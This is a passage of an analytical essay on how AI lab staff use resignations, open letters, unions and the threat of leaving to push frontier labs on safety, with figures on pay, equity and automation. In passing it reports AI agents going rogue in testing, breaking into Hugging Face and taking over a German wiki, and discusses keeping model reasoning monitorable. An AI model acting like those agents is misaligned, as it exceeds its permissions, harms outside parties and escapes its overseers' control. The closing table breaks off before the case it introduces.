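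In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but agreed that the access didn't meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's September promise. Amodei, meanwhile, had moved on to proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A resignation can lead a chief executive to make a promise while public attention is high, but the company usually decides what the promise means after most people have stopped paying attention.

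Another OpenAI employee, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, explained his resignation in The Atlantic in early October. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), but that its inevitable failures were becoming more serious as the technology improved. He gave the company's failure to stop its AI going rogue in testing as an example. He also described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices, so he was criticising the company's methods more than its staff. The November programme followed his essay by about six weeks, but Altman had promised it before Robinson's resignation became public, so it is poor evidence that Robinson had any effect.

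### Do the most worried people leave first?

Hirschman feared that the most concerned people leave first, so it is worth checking what happened to the teams these researchers left and where they went next.

| Who left | Known request before leaving | Where they went | What the employer did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's group, OpenAI, 2020–21 | None public | Founded Anthropic | Kept developing products |
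| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Computing power for his team | Anthropic | Broke up the team, set up a board safety committee |
| Sutskever, OpenAI, 2024 | None public | Founded Safe Superintelligence | The same |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | None public | No move to another lab announced | Went ahead with advertising |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | None public | Poetry | Thanked him for his work |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | None public | No move to another lab announced | Called for slower progress, promised embedded evaluators |
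| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | None public | No move to another lab announced | Started a limited version of a programme it had already promised |

The clearest evidence of a shrinking safety staff comes from OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had refused to sign its exit contract, told Fortune that August that the staff working on long-term AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He had left in April, so he was partly estimating from outside. He described people giving up individually and didn't think they had coordinated their departures. This is close to what Hirschman feared.

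OpenAI also disbanded the mission alignment team it had created in 2024, according to a Platformer report that CNN cited in February 2026. This is weaker evidence, because a company can end a team but keep its members on similar work. Some researchers also leave involuntarily. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute its reasons.

In September 2026 many worried people still worked at the labs, including Hubinger and Marks, who held senior posts at Anthropic, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, the labs haven't lost everyone who cares. But the people who left may have been more willing to act on their concern, and a poll of those who remained wouldn't show that difference.

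Many of those who left strengthened a rival they considered more careful. Leike continued his research at Anthropic, and Wang and Coxon moved there from other frontier labs. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. If he is right, the departures from OpenAI may have improved safety across the field, even though OpenAI itself became no more careful.

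That route would not have helped Coxon, who was already at the lab with the best reputation for safety and thought it was racing too. Others have left frontier labs altogether. Beth Barnes founded METR after working at OpenAI, and METR is now one of the four groups assessing OpenAI from inside. She hasn't described her exit as a protest, but her career suggests that someone who leaves a lab can sometimes regain access to it with more independence than an employee has.

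### Staying ahead for safety's sake

Moving to a more careful rival helps only if the rival doesn't make the whole field more dangerous. Shaya Zarkesh argues that staying ahead for safety's sake has sped up the race.

Anthropic's case illustrates the mechanism. Researchers leave a lab because they think it is careless, and start another. To study the most capable models and influence how the industry behaves, they need to build such models. That costs billions of dollars, so they have to attract investors and sell products. The old lab works faster because it has a strong competitor, and each company can point to the other as a reason not to slow down. Hirschman warned that competition can let a bad organisation decline further by drawing off its most vocal critics. Here competition could also do harm by making both companies hurry.

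Karpf writes that by 2026 Anthropic was beating OpenAI at its own game, and Nolan reports that some former employees said competitive pressure from OpenAI was straining Anthropic's mission. Both observations fit Zarkesh's argument. However, TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it was afraid of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic therefore didn't start the public chatbot race, but we can't tell from this whether the race would have been slower with one fewer leading competitor.

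Amodei defends building AI by arguing that refusing to do so would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He also hopes that a careful company can succeed commercially and make others compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. Altman provided a small example when he matched Anthropic's evaluator pledge on the day it was made. But the programme OpenAI started in November was narrower, which suggests that a rival may copy the announcement more readily than the practice.

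### The departures nobody sees

All these cases became public because somebody spoke or because the person leaving was famous. In February 2026 two of xAI's co-founders resigned within 24 hours of each other, leaving only half of the original group, and CNN couldn't establish why. Elon Musk said a reorganisation had required parting with some people. One of the two co-founders may also have objected to something the company did, but outsiders can't count protests that nobody voices. OpenAI's exit contracts must have hidden some such objections before May 2024.

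Threats that succeed in private are even harder to find, because neither the researcher nor the manager has any reason to tell a journalist. Public resignations therefore over-represent disputes in which the researcher didn't get what they wanted.

For example, suppose twenty researchers at a lab privately threaten to resign over safety in one year. Managers agree to the demands of twelve and refuse the other eight, who all resign, five quietly and three in public protest. Newspapers report three protest resignations and no concessions, although 60% of the threats worked. At another lab, twenty researchers make the same threat and managers refuse them all. Twelve were bluffing and stay, five leave quietly and three publicly explain why they left. The newspaper reports are the same, but none of the threats worked.

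## Staff letters, union votes and dismissals

A researcher who resigns in protest has no further say inside the company. In most organised dissent at AI companies, employees give up less, because they sign a letter and go back to work. In their letter of November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, but other campaigns have included no such threat, or only a handful of resignations that hinted at one. These other campaigns give some idea of what employees can achieve by speaking up when managers expect nearly all of them to stay.

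### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, a programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology, and most of its staff found out in early 2018. In April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the total later reached about 4,000. They asked Google to cancel the contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Google replied that the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only.

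The signatories made up a little under 5% of the staff. About a dozen people resigned, according to Gizmodo. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had also refused to build a security feature Google needed for sensitive military contracts.

On June 1, Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. The following week, Pichai published AI principles that committed Google not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. This promise was narrower than the one staff had asked for, and Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles.

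A dozen resignations are very few for a company of about 85,000 people, but the contract was small too. Press reports of internal emails put its initial value at about $15 million, with hopes that it would later grow to as much as $250 million a year. If each departure cost Google $1 million, the dozen resignations would have used up most of the initial value. Managers could also wonder how many other signatories might follow and how many graduates would turn down job offers. Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, which could refer to any of this or only to the bad press. The resignations may have helped the petition, but Google had fairly little to lose by giving up the contract.

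In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge, the main promise in its principles, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In July the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Almost immediately afterwards, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

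By then it was harder for an employee to leave over military work. In 2018 someone who objected to it could move to another AI lab that didn't do any. OpenAI's usage policy banned military uses until January 2024. After the Pentagon contracts of July 2025, an American researcher who wanted no connection with the military would probably have had to leave frontier development altogether. Google's managers also had more to lose by refusing, since the Pentagon was buying much more AI and could easily turn to a rival. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

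### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The staff letter "We Will Not Be Divided" also addressed the problem that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that could kill without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use and set a deadline of February 27. If Anthropic held out, officials could turn to OpenAI or Google.

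Staff at those two companies published an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. More than 300 people from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI had signed by the day of the deadline. By early March nearly 900 had signed, about 100 of them from OpenAI. The signatories wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, and that this could work only if none of them knew where the others stood. This extends the common knowledge argument from colleagues to rival companies.

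Anthropic refused to give in, and that Friday President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the agreement contained the same two limits, but critics doubted that its wording would enforce them. A few days later OpenAI added more explicit terms on surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned on March 7, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

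The letter failed in its main aim, since OpenAI and later Google reached agreements with the Pentagon. Staff pressure may have helped tighten OpenAI's terms, but customers were also cancelling subscriptions at the time. Kalinowski resigned after the changes, so her departure can't have caused them.

The employees could have moved to Anthropic, which did the same kind of research and had just refused what they wanted their own companies to refuse. A written threat to do so would have been fairly believable. But the signatories made no such threat, and few people are known to have moved for that reason.

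### The union vote at Google DeepMind

TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab's staff, had signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. The signatories got little in return. In spring 2025, after Google had dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, and that at least five had recently quit.

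In May 2026, union members at the lab voted to seek recognition for the Communication Workers Union and Unite to represent at least 1,000 staff. Their demands included a renewed promise not to develop weapons, independent ethical oversight and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Members of the Communication Workers Union reportedly voted 98% in favour, but they had already chosen to join the union, so the result is weak evidence of how many of their colleagues would support a strike. The vote also did not oblige Google to bargain. In Britain an employer can recognise a union voluntarily. If it won't, the union can apply to a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, and must show enough support among the workers concerned.

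Even a union that wins recognition this way has a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday, unless the employer agrees to more. To be lawful, a strike must be about matters such as working conditions or how the employer allocates work. A dispute over a researcher's right to refuse a project might qualify. One over whether Google should sell to the Pentagon would be less likely to, though staff could try to frame it as a dispute about the work they are told to do.

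A union would still let researchers threaten to strike, which the letters did not. Strikers can stop a lab's work for a week without giving up their jobs or equity, and British law protects people who take part in a lawful strike from dismissal. Researchers would therefore lose much less by striking than by quitting. London staff also can't rely on California's rule against noncompetes, so we would expect more organising there if Schoppa's argument about people with few ways out is right. One union campaign is weak evidence for that, since anger over military contracts explains it just as well.

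### "Pacing the Frontier"

Another letter drew signatures from across the industry and made no demand of an employer. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported 1,224 signatures the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the total at 1,324 on August 2.

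The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. They wanted the option to slow down later, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

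They turned to the government because a lab that slows down alone may fall behind a less careful one. Experts told Nolan that the labs wanted neutral rules that bound every company, and some way to verify that the others were slowing down. Geoff Penington, a signatory at OpenAI, also mentioned antitrust law, which can prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back. Threatening to quit would have been an odd way to pursue this, since the employer couldn't grant the request.

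There was also little disagreement between staff and management. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter, as did Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that both companies endorsed the letter and that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its language. Anthropic had publicly called for a globally coordinated way to pause on June 4, nearly eight weeks before the letter. The endorsements therefore don't show that staff pressure moved either company.

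Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn is a rough guide to a company's size. Press reports in March put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500, less than half of Trask's figure. OpenAI's signatories later numbered 394, just under 4% of Trask's total or 9% of the press figure. Both shares are far below the 95% or more who signed in November 2023, although this time the company endorsed the request. Fewer people may have signed partly because nobody's job or share sale depended on the outcome. thezvi points out that senior people were also more likely to sign than the average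 employee, so the percentages understate how much of the labs' expertise was on the list.

The wording was a compromise. People who disagreed about how dangerous AI is, or whether to slow down, could all support getting ready. thezvi thought this was about the strongest text that so many senior people would sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought it was too soft. He suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" would make readers think of AI models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity.

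Softer wording attracted more signatures, including those of executives, but required little of the companies. Both could endorse the letter the day it was published and keep training models. It contained no request with a deadline, so nobody could say a month later that the companies had failed to comply.

The letter may still have made later dissent easier. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks afterwards, colleagues considering agreeing with him publicly already knew that more than 1,300 people in the industry shared at least part of his concern. Amodei also adopted the word "pace" in his essay that September. But the Hugging Face incident had alarmed the same people, so we can't tell how much they would have said without the letter.

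### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni about two months after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which followed a week later, the three wrote that Wang had coined the term "pacing".

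OpenAI accused the three dismissed researchers of mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. On October 9 OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't say which person had broken which rule.

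Each of the three gave a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says managers told him in person, but not in writing, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI wrote its policies as the work went on, and that he tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

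Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of bad behaviour. A new design that wrote out less of its reasoning would make this harder. He says he discussed the project with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

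According to the letter, an executive had given Wang access to their email for recruiting, and OpenAI's IT staff failed to remove that access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Her case did not involve outside groups.

All three deny giving The Information the material for its article about a supposed new design that would be harder to monitor. They say they had no reason to leak it, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits.

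OpenAI's account and theirs might both be partly true. The company may have had a clear written policy while its safety teams had got used to looser practices, especially during a hurried investigation. A lab also has a legitimate interest in controlling what staff share outside the company, even with trustworthy recipients. But OpenAI has described the violations so vaguely that outsiders can't check whether it enforced an old rule or a new one. Korbak and colleagues make the same complaint, arguing that if conduct that was normal in September is grounds for dismissal in October, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed.

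The timing made suspicion likely, because in the same week OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned activity by its agents. It had also faced criticism for saying nothing for months after its agents took over a German wiki, until independent researchers revealed the incident. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers. But Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to a private safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

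OpenAI had already fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent some time on the safety team.

The three sent their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board committee it set up in the month Leike resigned. They wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and set clear rules for staff who work with outside groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to restrict evaluators' access. The first fear didn't come true, since METR was one of the four groups OpenAI chose in November. The fear about access seems better founded,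 because many safety researchers thought the access fell short of Altman's pledge.

### Why good job prospects didn't protect them

Their careers suggest that all three had good job options elsewhere. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. If good job prospects can protect safety researchers who speak up, they should have protected these three.

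But the option to leave only restrains an employer that wants the employee to stay. In the game described earlier, *L* is what the lab gains from keeping a researcher. Once managers have decided that they can't trust someone with confidential information, *L* may be negative, in which case they would welcome a threat to leave. OpenAI could also dismiss researchers before they threatened to resign. None of the three is known to have made such a threat, and they had already lost their access by the time they made their case in public.

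Another job can replace most of a researcher's salary, and perhaps some of the lost equity, but not their inside access to the lab. Korbak could influence the Hugging Face investigation because he had access to OpenAI's records and METR's questions. At a rival lab, he might earn as much but have no say over OpenAI. An accusation of mishandling secrets may also make other labs hesitate to hire a researcher, although outside safety groups might well see it differently.

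The effect on people who stayed could matter more than the loss of three researchers. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance of persuading managers to restore a safety test. As before, the test is worth 1 to the researcher and objecting has a downside of 0.1, so speaking up is worth 0.2 on average. Dismissal would cost the researcher 3, mostly in unvested equity. If the risk of being dismissed for objecting rises from zero to 10%, speaking up becomes worth −0.1, and the researcher keeps quiet. With these numbers, any risk above about one in fifteen has the same effect.

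Someone with an excellent offer elsewhere would lose less from being dismissed and might object anyway. The first to stay quiet would be those with the most unvested equity or the fewest alternatives. Vague rules make this worse, because a cautious employee who doesn't know exactly what is prohibited has to avoid some things that are allowed. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, it could reduce the effect by publishing exactly what staff may share with evaluators.

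Only their colleagues could have made OpenAI face serious consequences for the dismissals. Wang appealed to them, writing that "unless the employees take a stand now" more people would be pushed out. The letter closes with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which hundreds of employees had posted in November 2023 while demanding Altman's return. Forlini describes continuing debate and controversy inside the company, but employees do not appear to have jointly demanded reinstatement or resigned as a group over the dismissals.

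Some colleagues may have believed OpenAI, or felt that they didn't know enough to judge. But most of those who signed in November 2023 did so without knowing why the board had dismissed Altman. Their managers urged them to sign, they all had jobs waiting at Microsoft, and they had a share sale to save. An organiser in October 2026 would have had to start a petition against management, over a dispute about confidential information, a week after three colleagues lost their jobs.

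## How much the labs depend on researchers who could leave

OpenAI was willing to lose the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026, so they had no leverage over it. Outsiders can't tell how much a lab would lose if a particular researcher left, but figures on pay, turnover and staff numbers give a rough idea.

### What the bidding has done to pay

In spring 2024, experienced AI researchers and engineers were getting pay packages of up to $10 million, according to Fortune (2024). Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for talent in 2025 pushed packages for the top researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These are press reports about a few people, and such packages usually pay out over several years, largely in shares.

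The accounts Anthropic published for its stock-market listing are a better guide to what an ordinary employee costs. The company spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is about $1.2 million each at a yearly rate if divided among the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. The true average must be higher, because the company had fewer employees during the first half. This is an accounting cost rather than take-home pay, and a few very large pay packages could raise it a lot.

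Much of that cost is equity. Stock-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase over the first half of 2025, and cash pay for only $510 million. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers in August. Someone on such a salary may well hold equity worth several times as much.

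In October 2025 about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). Around 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the rest sold $8.3 million on average. Only employees who had held their shares for two years could sell, so newer colleagues might be just as rich on paper and still depend on their salaries.

### Cheap to join a rival, expensive to walk away

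Competition for researchers improves their alternatives mainly if they are willing to join another lab, because a rival can replace the equity they leave behind. A researcher who left frontier development altogether one year into a four-year, $16 million grant would lose $12 million.

If the share price then doubles, the researcher stands to lose $24 million instead. Each round of bidding can widen the gap further, because the employer may respond to outside offers with a bigger grant. In the earlier game, competition raises *E*, the gain from leaving, for a researcher who moves to a rival and lowers it for one who resigns in protest.

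Most people at these labs also joined too recently to have earned much of their equity. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four-fifths of them had been there for less than 21 months. On a normal four-year schedule, these newer employees would have earned less than half of their first grant.

The companies have made it easier to leave in the first few months. OpenAI no longer makes new employees wait before vesting begins, and Jacob Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's wait is six months. Neither policy does much about the three or four years of unvested equity that follow. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, did so after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested. If that is typical, unvested equity may delay protest resignations more often than it prevents them.

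Anthropic's shares began trading on November 18, 2026. The company had sold them to investors at $83, and they opened at $111.50 but had fallen to $88.30 by that Friday, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Insiders still held billions of shares they couldn't yet sell. The prospectus gives the earliest dates when they can sell them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

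Like the wait for a tender offer, this gives people who resign a reason to keep quiet, since damaging criticism could lower the share price before they can sell. OpenAI's employees may face a longer wait. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told employees in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner.

Earlier in 2026, investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from Anthropic's staff, but the staff sold less. Some may have expected a better price after the listing, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Those who held on to their shares kept more of their wealth tied to the company's success.

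A fall in the share price would have the opposite effect. If the researcher's $12 million in unvested shares fell to $6 million, quitting in protest would cost half as much, which could make researchers more willing to do it. But if the whole industry lost value, rivals might also reduce their offers, making it harder to find another lab that would pay as well.

### Money, computing power or values

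The best-known moves of 2026 happened within about a month. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, joined Anthropic on May 19. Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced they were leaving Google on June 18 and 19, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026).

Money doesn't seem to explain Jumper's move to Anthropic. A journalist who had interviewed him many times wrote in Fortune (2026) that he didn't seem to be driven mainly by money and would have left only for a better scientific opportunity. That is an outsider's judgement of his character, but it fits what other top researchers say about wanting computing power and a say in what gets built.

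Shazeer first left Google in 2021, after it refused to release a chatbot he had built with a colleague, and co-founded the start-up Character.AI. Three years later, Google spent about $2.7 billion to bring him back, 钛媒体 reports, but he stayed for less than two years. He had first left because Google was too cautious for him, so any lesson managers drew about keeping talented people may have been to release products sooner.

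Four-fifths of the employees Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to research cited in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025). By contrast, only three of the 14 people who wrote Meta's 2023 paper introducing its Llama model still worked at Meta in August 2025.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one covers everyone a company hired and the other covers a few well-known people whom rivals would have been eager to hire. The Anthropic group was also small. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that the company had 85 employees at the start of 2023, and many of them had joined when it was an obscure start-up. Their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of the thousands who have joined since the company became one of the most valuable in the world.

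The recruiting firm Christian & Timbers ranked Anthropic as the hardest company to poach from, followed by OpenAI and xAI, with Google DeepMind fifth, according to a Thai-language report on the news site RYT9 in August 2026. The firm presented the ranking to investors interested in engineers who work on site with customers, so it may not apply to researchers. xAI's third place is also odd, given that half of its co-founders had left by February.

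It is hard to tell whether people stay at Anthropic for its mission or its shares, because for several years both were reasons to stay. Anthropic seems unsure too, since it reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy. Others probably give the answer they think the interviewer wants, and Fore notes that some pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching.

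A better test of employees' priorities would be a safety decision that cost them a lot of money. If Anthropic delayed a model for six months and its shares fell by a third, the number of employees who left for OpenAI would be better evidence than any interview. Those who care about the mission would be less likely to leave over the delay, and might be more likely to leave if the company refused to delay. No frontier lab has yet run this test on a large scale.

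### A few people who are hard to replace

OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to about 770 that November, when about 745 of them signed a letter threatening to leave. By March 2026 it had about 4,500 employees, according to press reports. The same number of signatures would be 17% of the March 2026 staff. Matching the original share would take more than 4,200 signatures, mostly from people who weren't there in 2023.

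Another company would also have to be willing to hire them all. Microsoft's estimate of what hiring Altman and his team might cost came to about $32 million per employee. At that rate, 4,500 people would cost about $145 billion. Equity is worth a different amount now, so this is not a forecast, but few companies could make such an offer over a weekend.

Ordinary turnover also hides more departures in a larger company. If OpenAI's staff left at the rate Jackson reports for Anthropic's early hires, a little over 10% would go each year, or more than 450 people. Managers would already have to recruit that many replacements, so 150 unhappy people leaving one at a time over a year would barely stand out.

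But many employees at these labs aren't researchers. Of Anthropic's more than 500 open jobs in August, just over 60 were in AI research and engineering and about 90 were in sales. It's much easier to replace a salesperson than someone who has already trained a frontier model and knows why earlier attempts went wrong.

Such a person's departure can also cost the lab money by leaving its computers underused. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. If five people left and the lab couldn't make good use of a tenth of that capacity for a month, it would waste nearly $150 million, or about $30 million per person. Sales staff might cost far less to replace, so a company-wide average, such as Anthropic's $6.6 million of revenue per employee, is a poor measure of the damage any one departure would do.

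Curi found signs that top researchers do have this kind of influence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. An OpenAI investor said chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

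None of these accounts mentions an explicit threat to quit. The models of exit would predict this, since managers try to avoid a fight with people the lab badly wants to keep. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. Someone who dislikes the researchers' influence has little reason to invent it to flatter them, though blaming them may be convenient in a policy dispute.

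OpenAI said its positions were driven by what it was seeing in its own technology. Other sources told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash and had decided to shape rules that seemed inevitable. Backing a bill in its last days is consistent with either explanation. These were mostly decisions about politics, where a lab gives up less by yielding than it would by holding back a model.

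A commentary published by the Washington think tank Brookings similarly argues that a few committed employees can influence development, because building anything new takes many people. But there may be no employee who can stop a release alone, and leaders control the budgets, which can run to billions of dollars for a single model.

The people with the most influence are the least likely to stay for the money. Someone who sold $30 million of shares in 2025 can give up an unvested grant more easily than a colleague who arrived last spring. The newer researcher may be equally worried about a launch, but would lose more by leaving and would be missed less. Junior staff who threaten to quit probably need a few senior people to support them, because management can let them go if the senior people disagree with them.

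### When AI can do the researchers' work

Many researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink. One who had recently left a top AI company told CNN in September 2026 that models would become good enough to take over many employees' jobs, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). CNN's sources said this was one reason they were speaking up now. Axios also found researchers who thought they had less and less time left to command a premium for their expertise.

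Someone in this position has reason to use their influence soon and to ask for something that will last. The benefit of persuading a lab to delay one model ends when the model comes out. A binding right for outside evaluators to inspect every model would still restrict the lab after it no longer needed the people who demanded it. An informal promise would be worth much less, since the lab could drop it at that point.

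Much of the work is already automated. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic put Claude's share of its code contributions above 90% for September. The company also estimates, using ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

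OpenAI is moving the same way. One of its employees said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*).

These figures measure how much work AI does, not how easily a lab could do without the people who direct it. An engineer who used to write 100 lines of code a day may now check 800 written by Claude. If she leaves, the lab loses the person who knew which lines to trust. Anthropic also kept hiring quickly as Claude's share of the work grew, which suggests that people had not become easy to do without. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some employees at both companies described weeks-long development pushes with more than 90 hours of work a week.

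AI has also been much weaker at coming up with the ideas. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported an experiment in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, without having seen it. Even with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

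Anthropic's figures are compatible with Epoch's test, because a model can lead a quarter of a company's research projects, many of them routine, and still fail to invent a new training method. If that is what is happening, automation has so far reduced the bargaining power of people who run experiments more than that of people who come up with them. But the share of research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so this difference may not last long.

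The labs also have strong commercial reasons to automate further. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Researchers who succeed at this work will give the labs less reason to fear their leaving.

The earlier example of a $500 million launch shows how quickly that could happen. When each departure cost the lab $5 million, more than 100 people had to leave to stop the launch, and 150 were willing to go. If AI can take over most of their work and each departure costs only $2 million, more than 250 have to leave. Losing all 150 would then cost the lab $300 million, and the launch would go ahead.

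There is a good reply to this. Automation might leave a lab with far fewer researchers, each directing a large number of AI systems and each much harder to lose. Suppose that only 30 remain, and that each departure costs $20 million:

| Cost of each departure | Departures needed to stop the launch | People willing to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | More than 100 | 150 | Lab gives way |
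| $2 million | More than 250 | 150 | Launch goes ahead |
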